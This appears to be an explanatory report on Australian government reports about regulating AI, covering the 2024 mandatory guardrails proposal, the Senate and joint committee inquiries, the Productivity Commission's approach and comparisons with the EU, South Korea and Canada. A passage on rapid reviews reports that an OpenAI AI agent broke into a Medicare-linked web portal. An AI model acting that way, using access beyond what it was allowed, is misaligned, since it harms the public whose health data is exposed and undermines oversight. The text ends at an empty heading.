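# Australian government reports on artificial intelligence: what they recommended and how they compare with other countries' approaches

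## The reports, who wrote them and what force they have

Federal departments, committees of Parliament and official advisers have written reports on what artificial intelligence could do for Australia, what harm it could cause and what the government should do about both. Most were published after November 2022, when the release of ChatGPT drew public attention to AI, which Australian hospitals and airports already used. By early December 2026 there were about a dozen major reports, and Parliament had still passed no general law on AI.

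None of the reports is law. Ministers introduce nearly all the bills that pass, so a report usually changes the law only if the government acts on it. Australia's federal Parliament has two chambers, the House of Representatives and the Senate, and the party with a majority in the House forms the government. Labor, led by Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, has governed since May 2022, and the main opposition is the Coalition of the Liberal and National parties.

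### Who writes them

Departments write the papers closest to legislation, since the same officials would help draft any bill. In a consultation paper, a department describes a problem, lays out options and invites written comments by a set date. Nobody has to act on the result. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which leads on AI policy, worked with a temporary group of outside experts on its September 2024 paper on mandatory guardrails (ten binding duties for high-risk AI). It allowed four weeks for comment and received more than 300 responses. Dogan Kosterit (2026) recounts in *From proposed mandatory guardrails to the National AI Plan* that the government then decided not to proceed "at this time". Even a finished plan may commit ministers to little. The department's *National AI Plan* (2025) carries a standard disclaimer of any "commitment by the Commonwealth to a particular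 course of action".

Parliamentary committees are the bodies with real powers of investigation. One or both chambers appoint members from government and non-government parties to a committee and give it terms of reference. According to Parliament of Australia's *Infosheet 4*, anyone may send in a written submission, and the committee then questions some of the people who did, usually in public. Investigating committees can normally summon people and documents. Witnesses who refuse to answer or who lie risk a reprimand, a fine or imprisonment for contempt, but nobody can sue them over what they tell the committee. A company can ignore a consultation paper without penalty, but a summons is harder to ignore, at least for staff who are in Australia.

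Three of the main AI reports come from such committees, each of a different kind. A Senate select committee is appointed by the Senate alone for a single job and normally ceases to exist once it has reported. The Senate set up the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on 26 March 2024, and the committee received 245 public submissions and held six hearings. The Senate extended its deadline from September to 26 November so that members could see whether generative AI disrupted the American presidential election. They concluded that it had not done so significantly.

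A joint select committee also exists for one task and a limited time, but draws its members from both chambers. The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence dates from 20 August 2026. *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026), a note for clients of the law firm Clayton Utz, explains that the Coalition proposed the committee and the government agreed. Its 13 areas of inquiry ran from national security to copyright. Submissions closed on 14 September and the final report was due on 30 November, which gave the committee a little over three months, compared with the eight its Senate predecessor had taken.

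The Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit is a permanent committee under a 1951 Act. It watches how the government spends money and runs its agencies, and can choose its own subjects. In September 2024 it adopted an inquiry into how public sector bodies use and govern AI, so its report concerns the government's own conduct and has little to do with private companies.

The Productivity Commission is an independent advisory body outside Parliament, governed by the Productivity Commission Act 1998, and it usually studies how to raise living standards. The Treasurer sets the question for an inquiry. The Commission takes submissions, normally publishes an interim report for public comment, and then delivers a final report, which the government must table in Parliament but need not adopt. The Commission takes an economist's approach, in which a proposed rule has to justify its cost and those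 who want the rule usually have to prove that it does.

A rapid review is advice that the government orders for itself, often after something has gone wrong. In September 2026 OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, told Australian officials that in June one of its AI agents (software that carries out tasks on its own) had broken into a web portal linked to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government asked its own agencies for a review. No general law requires such a review to hold hearings, or ministers to publish it. On 10 November the government released 18 recommendations but withheld the report itself, and Albanese suggested the reason was national security, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's (PM&C) report has since appeared as *Rapid Review into Australian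 Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*.

Ministers accepted all 18 recommendations, but some of these call on the government only to "consider" or "explore" a measure. By accepting the third, for example, ministers agreed only to consider mandatory, time-bound safety reporting by AI developers. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) also notes that the published review creates no new duty.

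### Government responses and dissenting reports

After a parliamentary committee reports, the government is obliged to reply formally in what is called a government response, but ministers can reject any of the recommendations. A 1973 Senate resolution gives the government three months to reply, while the House allows six months. Gill (2023), writing for the Parliamentary Library, says the response usually answers each recommendation in one sentence, using "supports", "agrees in principle", "notes" or "does not support". Noting a recommendation commits ministers to nothing.

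A government faces few consequences for missing the deadline. In the House, according to Parliament of Australia's *Reports*, the minister must sign a statement explaining the delay and be available to answer the committee's questions about it. In the Senate, the President (the presiding officer) tables a list of overdue replies twice a year. Gill found no apparent penalty beyond that, and the oldest report then still on the list dated from 2002. In *Question to the Prime Minister*, the independent MP Chaney (2026) told Albanese that, of 78 committee reports since Labor took office in 2022, the government had answered four within six months and 57 not at all.

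The government treated the Senate's AI report similarly. A reply was due in late February 2025, but the Australian Government (2026) tabled one only on 1 April 2026, sixteen months after the report. An election in May 2025 explains part of the delay, though the deadline had already passed by then. More importantly, the government effectively rejected the committee's main proposal, a dedicated AI Act, when it published the National AI Plan in December 2025, four months before its formal reply. A Labor senator, Tony Sheldon, chaired the committee, but support from the government's own side of the Senate was evidently not enough to secure the Act.

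The House exempts the public accounts committee from its six-month procedure. The Department of Finance tells agencies to answer the committee's administrative recommendations in a document called an executive minute, and leaves policy recommendations to a government response. Ministers have no equivalent deadline for responding to the Productivity Commission or a rapid review.

The government's reply to the joint committee's report of 24 November 2026 is due in late February 2027 under the Senate's deadline and in late May under the House's. The government had already signalled AI legislation for early 2027, so a bill could reach Parliament before the reply does. The committee seems to have foreseen that a final report might come too late. On 12 October it sent Albanese a letter of early advice calling for independent safety checks on AI companies, as Xinhua reported in *Australian inquiry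 calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Four weeks later the government announced plans for such checks. Both were reacting to the Medicare breach, so the letter does not fully explain the government's decision, but it arrived while ministers were still deciding.

Members who disagree with their committee may attach a dissenting report. In House practice, each member has this right and can use it without getting permission or showing the chair the text beforehand. Members often label milder disagreement "additional comments". The 2024 Senate report includes a dissent from two Coalition senators, James McGrath and Linda Reynolds, and additional comments from the Greens and from the independent senator David Pocock. In *Dissenting report*, McGrath and Reynolds accepted that governing AI was one of the century's greatest policy challenges, but opposed any framework that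 would sacrifice the opportunities. Labor has no majority in the Senate and needs either the Coalition or the Greens to pass a contested bill, so a dissent is an early sign of how senators may vote.

### The documents in order

The earliest documents were voluntary. In November 2019 the industry department issued eight AI Ethics Principles, covering wellbeing, human-centred values, fairness, privacy and security, reliability and safety, transparency, contestability (a person's ability to challenge an outcome) and accountability. The AI Action Plan, released by Scott Morrison's Coalition government in June 2021, was mainly about growth, with public money for skills, business adoption and a new National AI Centre.

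The industry department's discussion paper of June 2023, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, made regulation the main question. The department noted that Australians were slower to adopt AI than people elsewhere, and put this down partly to low public trust. New safeguards might therefore help adoption as well as prevent harm. Before adding any, the department wanted to know how far consumer, corporate, criminal, online safety, copyright and privacy law already protected people. Such a review, which looks for harms from AI that existing laws do not cover, is called a gap analysis, and much of the later disagreement is about its result. In its interim response of January 2024, the government said that existing laws did not sufficiently prevent harm from AI in high-risk settings, and promised to consult on binding rules, which it did with the guardrails paper.

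- November 2019: AI Ethics Principles, from the industry department.
- June 2021: AI Action Plan, from the Morrison government.
- June 2023: *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, the industry department's discussion paper.
- January 2024: the government's interim response to comments on the discussion paper.
- September 2024: the industry department's proposals paper on mandatory guardrails.
- November 2024: final report of the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, with 13 recommendations.
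- March 2025: the public accounts committee's report on AI in the public sector.
- August 2025: the Productivity Commission's interim report on data and digital technology.
- 2 December 2025: the National AI Plan.
- December 2025: the Productivity Commission's final report on data and digital technology.
- 1 April 2026: the government's response to the Senate committee.
- 10 November 2026: the rapid review's 18 recommendations.
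- 24 November 2026: the joint committee's final report, with more than 40 recommendations.

At state level, New South Wales has a parliamentary inquiry into data centres, and South Australia announced a royal commission on AI in 2026.

### Terms, and the three main positions

The Senate committee defined AI as an engineered system that generates predictions, content, recommendations or decisions "without explicit programming". That definition covers weather forecasting and Netflix recommendations. A law that applied to all such systems would be far too broad, so anyone who wants to regulate AI has to specify a narrower set, and most of the terms in these reports exist for that purpose.

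High-risk AI means uses of AI, or models, that are likely enough to cause serious harm to warrant special duties. Software that ranks job applicants is a typical example, since a hidden bias could shut people out of work without their knowing why. A general-purpose AI model is one that people can put to many uses its developer did not specify. The same language model may sit behind a chatbot, a translation service and an advertising tool. Such models are hard to classify as high-risk because risk usually depends on the use, and they have no fixed use.

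In its 2026 proposal, the government defines a frontier AI company as a developer of the most technologically advanced models, such as OpenAI. Two years earlier, the Senate committee had defined frontier models as general-purpose systems whose capabilities could severely threaten public safety and global security, so a model could meet only one of the two definitions. Technology-neutral law governs conduct or harm whatever tool a person uses. The standard example is consumer law, under which a shop that misleads its customers breaks the law whether it does so through a salesman or a chatbot. Automated decision-making is the use of software, with or without AI, to make or help make decisions about people. It comes up mostly in connection with government agencies.

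The reports disagree about which of these categories should carry the legal weight. In Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024), the majority of the Senate committee called for one new Act covering high-risk uses across the economy, expressly including general-purpose models. The National AI Plan, with the Productivity Commission's support, favoured existing technology-neutral laws, with advice from a new AI Safety Institute that tests models but makes no rules. Since 10 November 2026 the government has planned mandatory safety and security duties for frontier AI companies under a regulator that could impose significant penalties, and the joint committee's final report two weeks later also proposed an AI safety regulator, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

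## The case for one law covering high-risk uses of AI

Most Australian laws that apply to AI take effect after something has gone wrong. If a biased program marks down a woman's job application, she can complain of sex discrimination, but she first has to learn that a program was involved and then find evidence of how it treated her. Supporters of a single AI law want the companies that build and use such programs to check them for bias before she applies. Australia already takes this approach with medical devices, which manufacturers can sell only after meeting safety obligations.

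The Department of Industry, Science and Resources set out the case for one law most fully in its September 2024 proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*. The paper proposed ten duties, a test for deciding which AI they would cover, and three ways of putting them into law. Two months later, the majority of the Senate committee chose the most far-reaching option, a new AI Act.

The department gave several reasons for treating AI differently from other software. One flawed program can repeat the same mistake across an economy, and often nobody can trace how it reached a decision. Many statutes are written as if a human made the decision. They also tend to put duties on the business that uses a product, but many faults arise earlier, when a developer chooses data and trains the model. An employer who buys a biased program usually cannot fix it.

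The department cited cases in which harm had already happened. Amazon scrapped a recruitment program that favoured men. In a 2019 test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, face-matching software wrongly matched African American faces up to 100 times as often as white ones. An AI-driven device overestimated blood oxygen in patients with darker skin, and doctors undertreated them as a result. Most of the cases come from overseas, and some of the conduct would probably have broken Australian discrimination law anyway. But the cases support the department's narrower point that few Australian rules require anyone to check for such faults before release.

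### What would count as high-risk

The department proposed that each organisation assess its own system, by weighing the risk of harm to:

- a person's rights, under Australian human rights law or the treaties Australia has joined
- a person's physical or mental health or safety
- a person's legal position or reputation, or something of similar weight
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups
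- the economy, society, the environment or the rule of law.

It would then judge how severe and widespread the harm could be, based on how likely it is, how many people it might affect, who they are and how well any safeguards work. The definition refers to treaties because Australia, unlike Canada or the European Union (EU), has no national charter of rights it could refer to instead.

The alternative to defining high risk by principles is to list the uses, as the EU did and Canada proposed. A list lets a business check whether its use is covered, but lawmakers will leave things out, and an entry as broad as "employment" also catches harmless software. The department leaned towards principles, with examples to show where the line might fall. An automated CV scanner that judges whether someone suits a job would be high-risk, and a rostering program that ignored an employee's caring duties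 might be. A program that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not be, nor would face recognition that unlocks a phone. Whether a shop's use of face recognition against theft was high-risk would depend on what the shop did with the results.

The department also asked whether Australia should ban some uses outright, but proposed no bans of its own.

### The ten guardrails

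An organisation that develops or deploys high-risk AI would have to do the following. (To deploy a system, in the department's usage, is to supply it or use it to provide a product or service.)

1. *Set up and publish an accountability process.* It would cover who is responsible for what, how the organisation manages data and risk, and what training staff receive. The organisation as a whole would answer for compliance.
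2. *Manage risks.* The organisation would look for possible harm to people, groups and society before the system goes into use, reduce what it finds, and keep looking afterwards. If a risk is severe enough, it should reconsider using the system at all.
3. *Look after data.* Training data would have to be lawful, secure, representative and fit for the purpose, and developers would disclose where it came from.
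4. *Test, then monitor.* Testing would come before release and would use measurable standards. A developer of face recognition, for example, would compare its accuracy across social groups.
5. *Keep a human in control.* Someone qualified must be able to understand what the system is doing and step in. Where that is impractical in real time, a person must be able to review the decision later and reverse it.
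6. *Tell people.* They should know when AI makes or informs a decision about them, and when they are dealing with an AI. Organisations would also use their best efforts to make AI-generated content detectable, for instance by watermarking it.
7. *Let people challenge the result.* This means an internal complaints process, with enough information about the decision for a complaint to be worth making.
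8. *Share information along the supply chain.* Developers would explain the limits and risks of a system to the businesses that deploy it, and those businesses would report serious failures back.
9. *Keep records.* Regulators could ask for them. Developers of the largest models with potentially dangerous capabilities would also have to disclose their training runs to the government.
10. *Assess conformity.* Before a system goes on the market, someone checks it against the other guardrails and certifies it. The check would recur periodically, and after any significant change.

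The government released a Voluntary AI Safety Standard at the same time. The first nine of its ten guardrails are nearly the same as the proposed mandatory ones, but the tenth is to consult the people affected, not to certify compliance. A mandatory scheme would therefore have added legal force and a formal check, and left the daily work much the same.

The department left open whether the developer, an outside firm or a regulator would carry out the formal check. A developer that certifies itself may produce little more than paperwork, but outside checks need assessors with the right expertise, and the department was unsure whether there were enough of them.

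### A CV-screening tool, step by step

Suppose a Sydney software company sells a tool that scores job applicants from their CVs, and a supermarket chain uses the scores to decide whom to interview. The software company is the developer and the supermarket chain is the deployer. Both would have duties under almost every guardrail, but their duties would differ.

| Guardrail | Software company | Supermarket chain |
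|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Publishes who is responsible for the tool and how it will comply | Publishes who oversees the tool in use |
| 2. Risk | Looks for foreseeable harms, such as low scores for people with career breaks | Follows the instructions and assesses the risks for its own applicants |
| 3. Data | Checks and documents the CVs it trained the tool on | Does the same for any data it adds, such as its past hiring records |
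| 4. Testing | Tests the scores for accuracy and fairness before sale | Watches for new problems once recruiters start using the tool |
| 5. Human control | Builds in a way for a person to understand and override a score | Trains recruiters to question the scores |
| 6. Telling people | Makes any text the tool generates, such as rejection emails, detectable as AI output | Tells applicants that AI informs the decision |
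| 7. Challenge | No duty | Runs a complaints process for rejected applicants |
| 8. Sharing information | Explains the tool's data, limits and risks to the chain | Reports failures to the software company |
| 9. Records | Keeps records of design, data and tests | Keeps records of how it used the tool |
| 10. Conformity | Has the tool assessed before release | May need a new assessment if it retrains the tool |

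The guardrails would leave a rejected applicant better off than she is under present law. She would know that a program had scored her, she could ask the chain to reconsider, and there would be records of whether anyone had tested the tool on women. The guardrails would not by themselves give her compensation. The department put off decisions about enforcement and liability until the government had chosen a legal form for the guardrails.

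Dividing the duties gets harder if the chain retrains the tool on CVs from its own successful employees, which can teach the tool to prefer people who resemble those already hired. The department defined a developer as anyone who designs, builds, trains, adapts or combines AI, so the chain might also have a developer's duties. In the EU, a business takes on the maker's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts its own name on it. The department asked how much a business should be able to adapt a tool before it took on a developer's duties.

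The tool may also run on another firm's large language model. The software company may then have no access to the model's training data and no way to remove a bias it finds in the model. It would have to rely on what the model's developer told it under the eighth guardrail. This is one reason the department wanted duties on the developers of general-purpose models too.

### General-purpose models

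The department's principles are based on how a system is used, so they do not suit general-purpose models, which have no fixed use. The department also worried that a danger might become foreseeable only when it was too late to prevent. It therefore proposed to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose models. Its definition of these models, adapted from Canada's bill, covered any model that people can use or adapt for a variety of purposes.

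That definition has no lower limit, so it covers a small free model that runs on a laptop as well as the most powerful system on the market. Yet in another passage the department described this category as covering only advanced, highly capable models. It asked for views on a technical threshold, such as 10^25 or 10^26 calculations. Its glossary explains the unit as a measure of a computer's speed, but such thresholds normally count all the calculations used to train a model. The department had already used a narrower category in the ninth guardrail, which would require only developers of large, state-of-the-art models to disclose their training runs.

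Treating all general-purpose models as high-risk would also create a difficulty for the businesses that use them. A plumber who puts an off-the-shelf chatbot on his website deploys such a model, so on a literal reading he would have to meet the guardrails too, including publishing an accountability process. The department almost certainly did not intend this, and it asked whether a smaller set of guardrails would suit some models.

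### Three ways to put the guardrails into law

Under Option 1, ministers would amend existing laws one at a time. Businesses would keep the regulators they know, and each sector could fit the guardrails to its own risks. Medical device software would be easy to cover, because the law on therapeutic goods already includes checks before sale. Where the law has no such checks, the regulator would have no power to impose them. Some regulators might lack the staff or interest to act. A company that works in several sectors could also face several versions of the same duty. The department compared this option with the approach of Rishi Sunak's Conservative government in Britain, which gave existing regulators five principles to apply.

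Option 2 is a framework law. One statute would define high-risk AI and the guardrails, but its provisions would have no force until Parliament amended other laws to refer to them. The Regulatory Powers (Standard Provisions) Act 2014 similarly sets out investigation and enforcement powers that other Acts can adopt. A framework law would give everyone the same definitions, but existing regulators would enforce the rules with their existing powers, so a developer whom no regulator can reach today would remain out of reach.

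Option 3 is a new AI Act that would impose duties directly on companies. An independent regulator, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers, would enforce it. The Act would set a minimum standard across the economy but would not apply where a sector's own law was at least as strict, so the Therapeutic Goods Administration could continue to regulate medical device software. The drawbacks are the cost of setting up a regulator and the likelihood of overlapping duties if Parliament drafts the exceptions badly.

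The department did not formally choose an option. According to its analysis, however, only an AI Act would both cover every sector and place duties on developers before release. The department also warned that Option 1 might need parts of the other two options to work.

### What the Senate committee heard and recommended

The paper drew praise from both the technology industry and legal experts. The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA, 2024), a technology industry group that had taken part in the expert group advising on the guardrails, welcomed them and urged ministers to adopt them before the next election. The Law Council of Australia's *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024) praised the paper as carefully prepared. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney and another member of the expert group, also welcomed the paper,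 according to ADM+S Centre's *Australian Government proposes 'Mandatory Guardrails' for High-Risk AI* (2024).

Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, the second chapter of the Senate committee's report, summarises evidence the committee took over the same months. The Regional Universities Network and the Human Rights Law Centre favoured something like the EU's law. The law centre particularly wanted the EU law's documentation rules, so that outsiders could see how companies had built their systems. SBS, a public broadcaster, thought a standalone Act unnecessary, and the Financial Services Council warned against red tape in industries that already had rules. Lorraine Finlay, the Human Rights Commissioner, wanted the government to use and adapt existing laws first, then write AI-specific rules for any remaining gaps. The Kingston AI Group proposed an audit body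 that would hold AI companies to the claims they make about their products, instead of a fixed set of legislated requirements.

The committee's majority supported an AI Act in its first recommendation. They rejected Option 1 because it would leave rules inconsistent across sectors. They saw merit in a framework law but feared that ministers would reform some areas first and forget people's rights in others. AI was also changing so quickly that Parliament might have to update dozens of statutes repeatedly. The senators accepted that an Act could duplicate existing duties and asked only that its drafters minimise this. The committee also wanted changes to some particular laws, which an Act would not rule out.

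The second recommendation was to define high-risk AI by principles, supplemented by a non-exhaustive list of examples. The list could name CV scanners, and a use that nobody had thought of in 2024 could still qualify under the principles. The Law Council and the Tech Council of Australia, which represents technology companies, had both supported this approach. The committee also wanted the definition to include AI that affects people's rights at work, so the supermarket chain would have found it hard to argue that its tool was not covered.

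In its third recommendation, the committee called for the list to include general-purpose models. Its members had questioned Amazon, Google and Meta at length and were plainly irritated by the answers. They sent Google a list of 28 of its products and asked which had supplied user data for training. Google replied that it trained its models on publicly available data. Meta confirmed that it had trained on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, but did not say whether it had used private messages. The committee also cited Stanford University's May 2024 transparency index, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 49 out of 100, Google's Gemini 47 and Amazon's Titan 41.

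This evidence supports a duty of disclosure. It is less clear that it shows general-purpose models are dangerous, which is what "high-risk" is supposed to mean. Several of the committee's other reasons, including market power and the use of copyrighted works, concern the conduct of large companies and would apply whatever those companies sold. The recommendation also has a drafting problem, because it puts models on a list of *uses* and leaves unclear whether using such a model for a harmless purpose counts as high-risk.

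*Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), the report of the Senate committee of that name, lists the six members the committee had when it reported. Four of them supported its call for an AI Act: two Labor senators, the Greens' David Shoebridge and the independent David Pocock. Shoebridge and Pocock both wanted more than the majority proposed. The Coalition's two senators dissented, and the government later declined to legislate.

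The Australian Greens thought the focus on high-risk AI too narrow. In their view, ordinary uses also carry risks, even where the use is mostly beneficial, and the report had barely considered them. They asked for:

- a national strategy for AI, covering investment, jobs and the environment
- guidance to stop companies from reading old contracts as permission to train AI on a performer's voice, likeness or work
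- a rule that agencies may leave a decision to software alone only where the people concerned would be better off
- a plan to limit the energy and water that data centres use.

These requests are broad, and only the one on automated decisions would restrict when an organisation may use AI. The Greens have continued to argue for a more unified approach. In a September 2026 statement, Shoebridge complained that responsibility for AI was still spread across the government and a jumble of laws (Australian Greens, 2026).

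In *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, Pocock (2024) was mainly concerned with timing. He backed every recommendation but wanted the guardrails in a bill by the next sitting period. He also asked for a ban on AI in electoral material before the next election, funding in the next budget for a national AI safety centre, and a bill to strengthen copyright. He wrote in the last sitting week of 2024, and no guardrails bill was before Parliament when Australians voted the following May. In late 2025, the government announced the AI Safety Institute, which is similar to the centre he had requested.

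### The closest laws abroad

The department and the committee both argued that an AI Act would bring Australia into line with comparable countries. They relied mainly on the EU and Canada for this comparison in 2024, but the position in both has since changed. South Korea, which the committee's report presented mainly as a country with rules for particular sectors, now has a general AI law in force.

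The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI by risk. Since February 2025 it has banned a few practices altogether, such as social scoring (rating people on their general behaviour) and manipulation that impairs a person's ability to decide. High-risk systems are legal but heavily regulated. They include AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery, and uses in eight listed areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Chatbots and AI-generated content are subject to disclosure rules, and most other AI faces no new rules.

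Software that filters job applications is on the EU's list of high-risk uses. Its maker must manage risks, check the training data, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment before sale. For most of the listed uses, the maker carries out the assessment itself. The employer must follow the instructions, assign a competent person to supervise the tool, and tell its workers and the applicants about it. Fines for breaching these duties can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Australian guardrails are similar because the department drew on the EU's text for most of them. The main differences are that the department proposed no bans, used principles instead of a list to identify high-risk uses, and treated general-purpose models as high-risk, whereas the EU has separate rules for them.

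The EU's high-risk duties have not yet taken effect. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus moved the date for the eight listed areas from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Mills explains in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). The date for AI in regulated products is now August 2028. The duties did not change, and the date for disclosing chatbots remained August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, describes a law that applies in part and will take full effect in 2028. The amendment also simplified duties for smaller organisations and added restrictions on sexual deepfakes made without consent and on AI-generated child abuse material, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*.

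**South Korea.** The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, a month after the Senate committee reported, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Like Option 3, it is a single law for the whole economy, although much of it concerns support for the Korean AI industry. It regulates "high-impact" AI in named areas, including hiring, lending, health care, energy and transport. Companies in those areas must tell users in advance that they are using AI, manage the risks, provide for human supervision and be able to explain results. The Act contains no bans. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly 20,000 US dollars, which is too little to matter to a large developer, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year. A Korean version of the guardrails would thus cost businesses much less than the European one, but it would also be a much weaker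 deterrent.

The department modelled Option 3 more closely on Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act than on the EU's law. The Canadian government introduced the bill in June 2022 and proposed major amendments in November 2023. These listed classes of "high-impact" systems, including hiring, health care and the moderation of online content, and added duties for general-purpose models. The bill left out medical devices and other systems that comparable rules already covered, and the department borrowed this idea to prevent duplication. In December 2024, Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman's *AI regulation in Australia opportunities and challenges* presented the two countries as facing the same choice. On 6 January 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and every unfinished government bill, including this one. The election that April removed any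 chance of reviving it. Canada's Parliament never voted on the final text, so nobody knows whether its system of exceptions would have worked.

### Is the category too broad?

Critics object that "high-risk" would cover far too much. One of the department's principles covers harm to the economy, society or the environment, which almost any successful product could cause. Businesses would have to apply the principles themselves, and a cautious one would probably classify harmless software as high-risk to be safe, then pay for tests, records and certificates that protect nobody. Including every general-purpose model makes this worse. Several of the firms that develop these models opposed the committee's view on those grounds and complained of the burden.

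Some European critics say much the same about the EU's AI Act, which has a narrower definition. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendment allowed more time without fixing this. Banks welcomed the extra time (Clancy, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, 2026).

Supporters reply that critics overlook the last step in the principles, which requires an organisation to weigh how severe, widespread and likely a harm is. They say this step excludes the payroll program. The department was also willing to add exceptions, and pointed to the EU's. Under the EU's rules, a system on the list can escape the duties if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human to assess, but not if it profiles people. Software that only converts CVs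 into a common format could therefore avoid the duties, but software that scores the applicants could not. On general-purpose models, the committee replied that companies rich enough to build them can afford to comply.

The reply is persuasive for ordinary uses but weak for models. Considering severity and allowing exceptions would narrow the range of uses covered, and the committee's list of examples would have given businesses more certainty than principles alone. But the committee's point about money applies to Google, not to a university team or a start-up that adapts a free model, either of which would count as a developer under the department's definition. A threshold based on computing power or capability would answer most of this objection, but smaller models would then be covered only by the rules on particular uses.

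Neither side can yet point to results that settle the matter. The EU has postponed its high-risk duties, Korea's are less than a year old and carry no fines for now, and Canada's never became law. The European delay is weak evidence against having a high-risk category, because the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were also late. But it does show that a law of this kind can take years to apply after it passes, and an Australian Act that relied on the same standards would have had to wait for them too.

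## The case for relying on existing laws first

An employer who turns women away because of their sex breaks the law whether a manager or a program reads the CVs. People who want to rely on existing laws argue that Parliament has already outlawed many of the harms that worry supporters of an AI Act, so officials should find out where those laws fail before anyone writes new rules for one technology. They accept that AI can do serious damage, but they would make whoever wants a new rule prove the need for it, whereas the 2024 guardrails would have made companies show that their products were safe.

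Two Coalition senators argued for relying on existing laws first in November 2024. The Productivity Commission developed the idea into a method during 2025, and the Labor government adopted the general idea that December.

### The Productivity Commission's test

In December 2024 the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, asked the Productivity Commission for reforms that would raise productivity. The Commission published *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) as an interim report in August and sent Chalmers the final version on 10 December. The two commissioners responsible, Stephen King and Julie Abramson, expected large gains from AI and thought that badly designed rules could prevent some of them.

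They also thought that AI mostly makes old harms easier to commit and more common. People faked compromising photographs long before AI, but it took skill and time. Regulators should therefore look at the additional risk, meaning the harm that AI causes beyond what would happen without it. If a hiring program treats one woman in twenty unfairly and the recruiters it replaced treated one in ten unfairly, women are better off with the program, and a rule that made it too expensive to use would hurt them.

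The Commission's advice amounts to the following sequence:

1. *Identify the harm.* Find out how people use AI in a particular field, whether it makes serious harm more likely, and who is in a position to prevent it.
2. *Ask whether existing law reaches it.* If it does, better guidance, more money for the regulator or higher penalties may be enough.
3. *If not, change the law.* This may mean clarifying a definition, extending an Act or passing a new technology-neutral law.
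4. *Write AI-specific rules only as a last resort*, and only for the use that causes the problem.

Agencies would do this work in the fields they already know, consulting businesses and consumers. The Commission recommended the Therapeutic Goods Administration's review of its own legislation as a template.

It also described four ways in which AI can open a gap in the law:

- *AI creates a new harm, or makes a rare one common.* The Commission's example is sexual deepfakes. Parliament responded in 2024 with an offence that covers sharing sexual images without consent, whether the images are real or fake.
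- *The law covers the harm, but perhaps not when someone uses AI.* Consumer law puts duties on a product's "manufacturer", for instance, and it can be unclear which of the firms behind an AI product that is. Parliament can amend the definition.
- *The law covers AI, but AI makes breaches far more frequent.* Fraud is an example. Stronger enforcement comes first, and AI-specific law only if that fails.
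- *The law covers AI, but nobody can establish who is liable.* Several firms may have built the system, or its workings may be too obscure to prove what caused the harm. The Commission offered no general remedy for this, because it thought the answer would differ from one law to the next.

Under this test, officials assessing the CV-screening tool from the guardrails debate would first ask whether it marks down more women than human recruiters did. Discrimination law covers the supermarket chain in either case. If rejected applicants could not prove their complaints, the government might fund more investigations, or require all employers to record how they choose whom to interview. It would consider a duty to test hiring software only if that failed. Until then, rejected applicants would keep their current rights but would not get the notice and testing that the guardrails would have provided.

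### Why AI-specific law comes last

The Commission preferred technology-neutral law for several reasons. A law against reckless discrimination by AI leaves a loophole for the same conduct by other means, and it may become outdated when the next technology arrives. It also penalises a firm for choosing AI over an older method that does just as much harm.

The Commission accepted that this preference has limits. Australia requires each car model to meet design rules before anyone can import it, because general law would not deal adequately with design defects. Supporters of the guardrails could say that AI is like a car, since buyers cannot inspect it and the maker is best placed to fix it. The Commission did not rule out this argument, but it wanted someone to show that it holds for each use of AI before a rule is written.

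The Commission cited studies of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, as evidence of the economic harm heavy regulation does. They found that European firms cut their data storage by 26 per cent relative to American ones, that venture investment in technology fell by 24 per cent, and that the number of new apps entering the market halved. The Commission acknowledged that most of this evidence is short-term and that firms may have adapted since. A bigger problem is that the GDPR is itself technology-neutral, covering personal data in a paper filing system as well as in a computer. The studies are therefore a good reason to worry about burdensome rules, but they don't show that AI-specific rules are more burdensome than general ones.

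Businesses also told the Commission that uncertainty was holding them back. The AIIA, the industry group that had welcomed the guardrails in 2024 and wanted them before the election, now complained that unfinished law-making had produced a "wait-and-see" effect, and it supported using existing frameworks. The accounting software company MYOB asked whether the guardrails were still coming, and when. Montu, a medicinal cannabis company, feared overregulation but said a lack of clear rules was also risky. Passing the guardrails might have ended much of this uncertainty, as dropping them did, although the Commission replied that businesses would then have had to wait for courts to interpret an untested law.

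The Commission made three criticisms of the guardrails. First, they would apply to every high-risk use, regardless of what existing law already covered. This is slightly unfair to the department, since the AI Act it described would not have applied where sector laws were at least as strict. Second, the guardrails could have treated everyday chatbots such as ChatGPT as inherently high-risk. Third, they regulated processes, such as testing and record-keeping, and a company can follow a process and still cause harm.

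The Commission thought them sound as voluntary guidance, though. Larger companies said they already did much the same, so a mandate would have cost them little and changed little. Its main effect would have been on companies that do not follow the guidance, which are presumably the ones that most need a rule.

### What changed between the two reports

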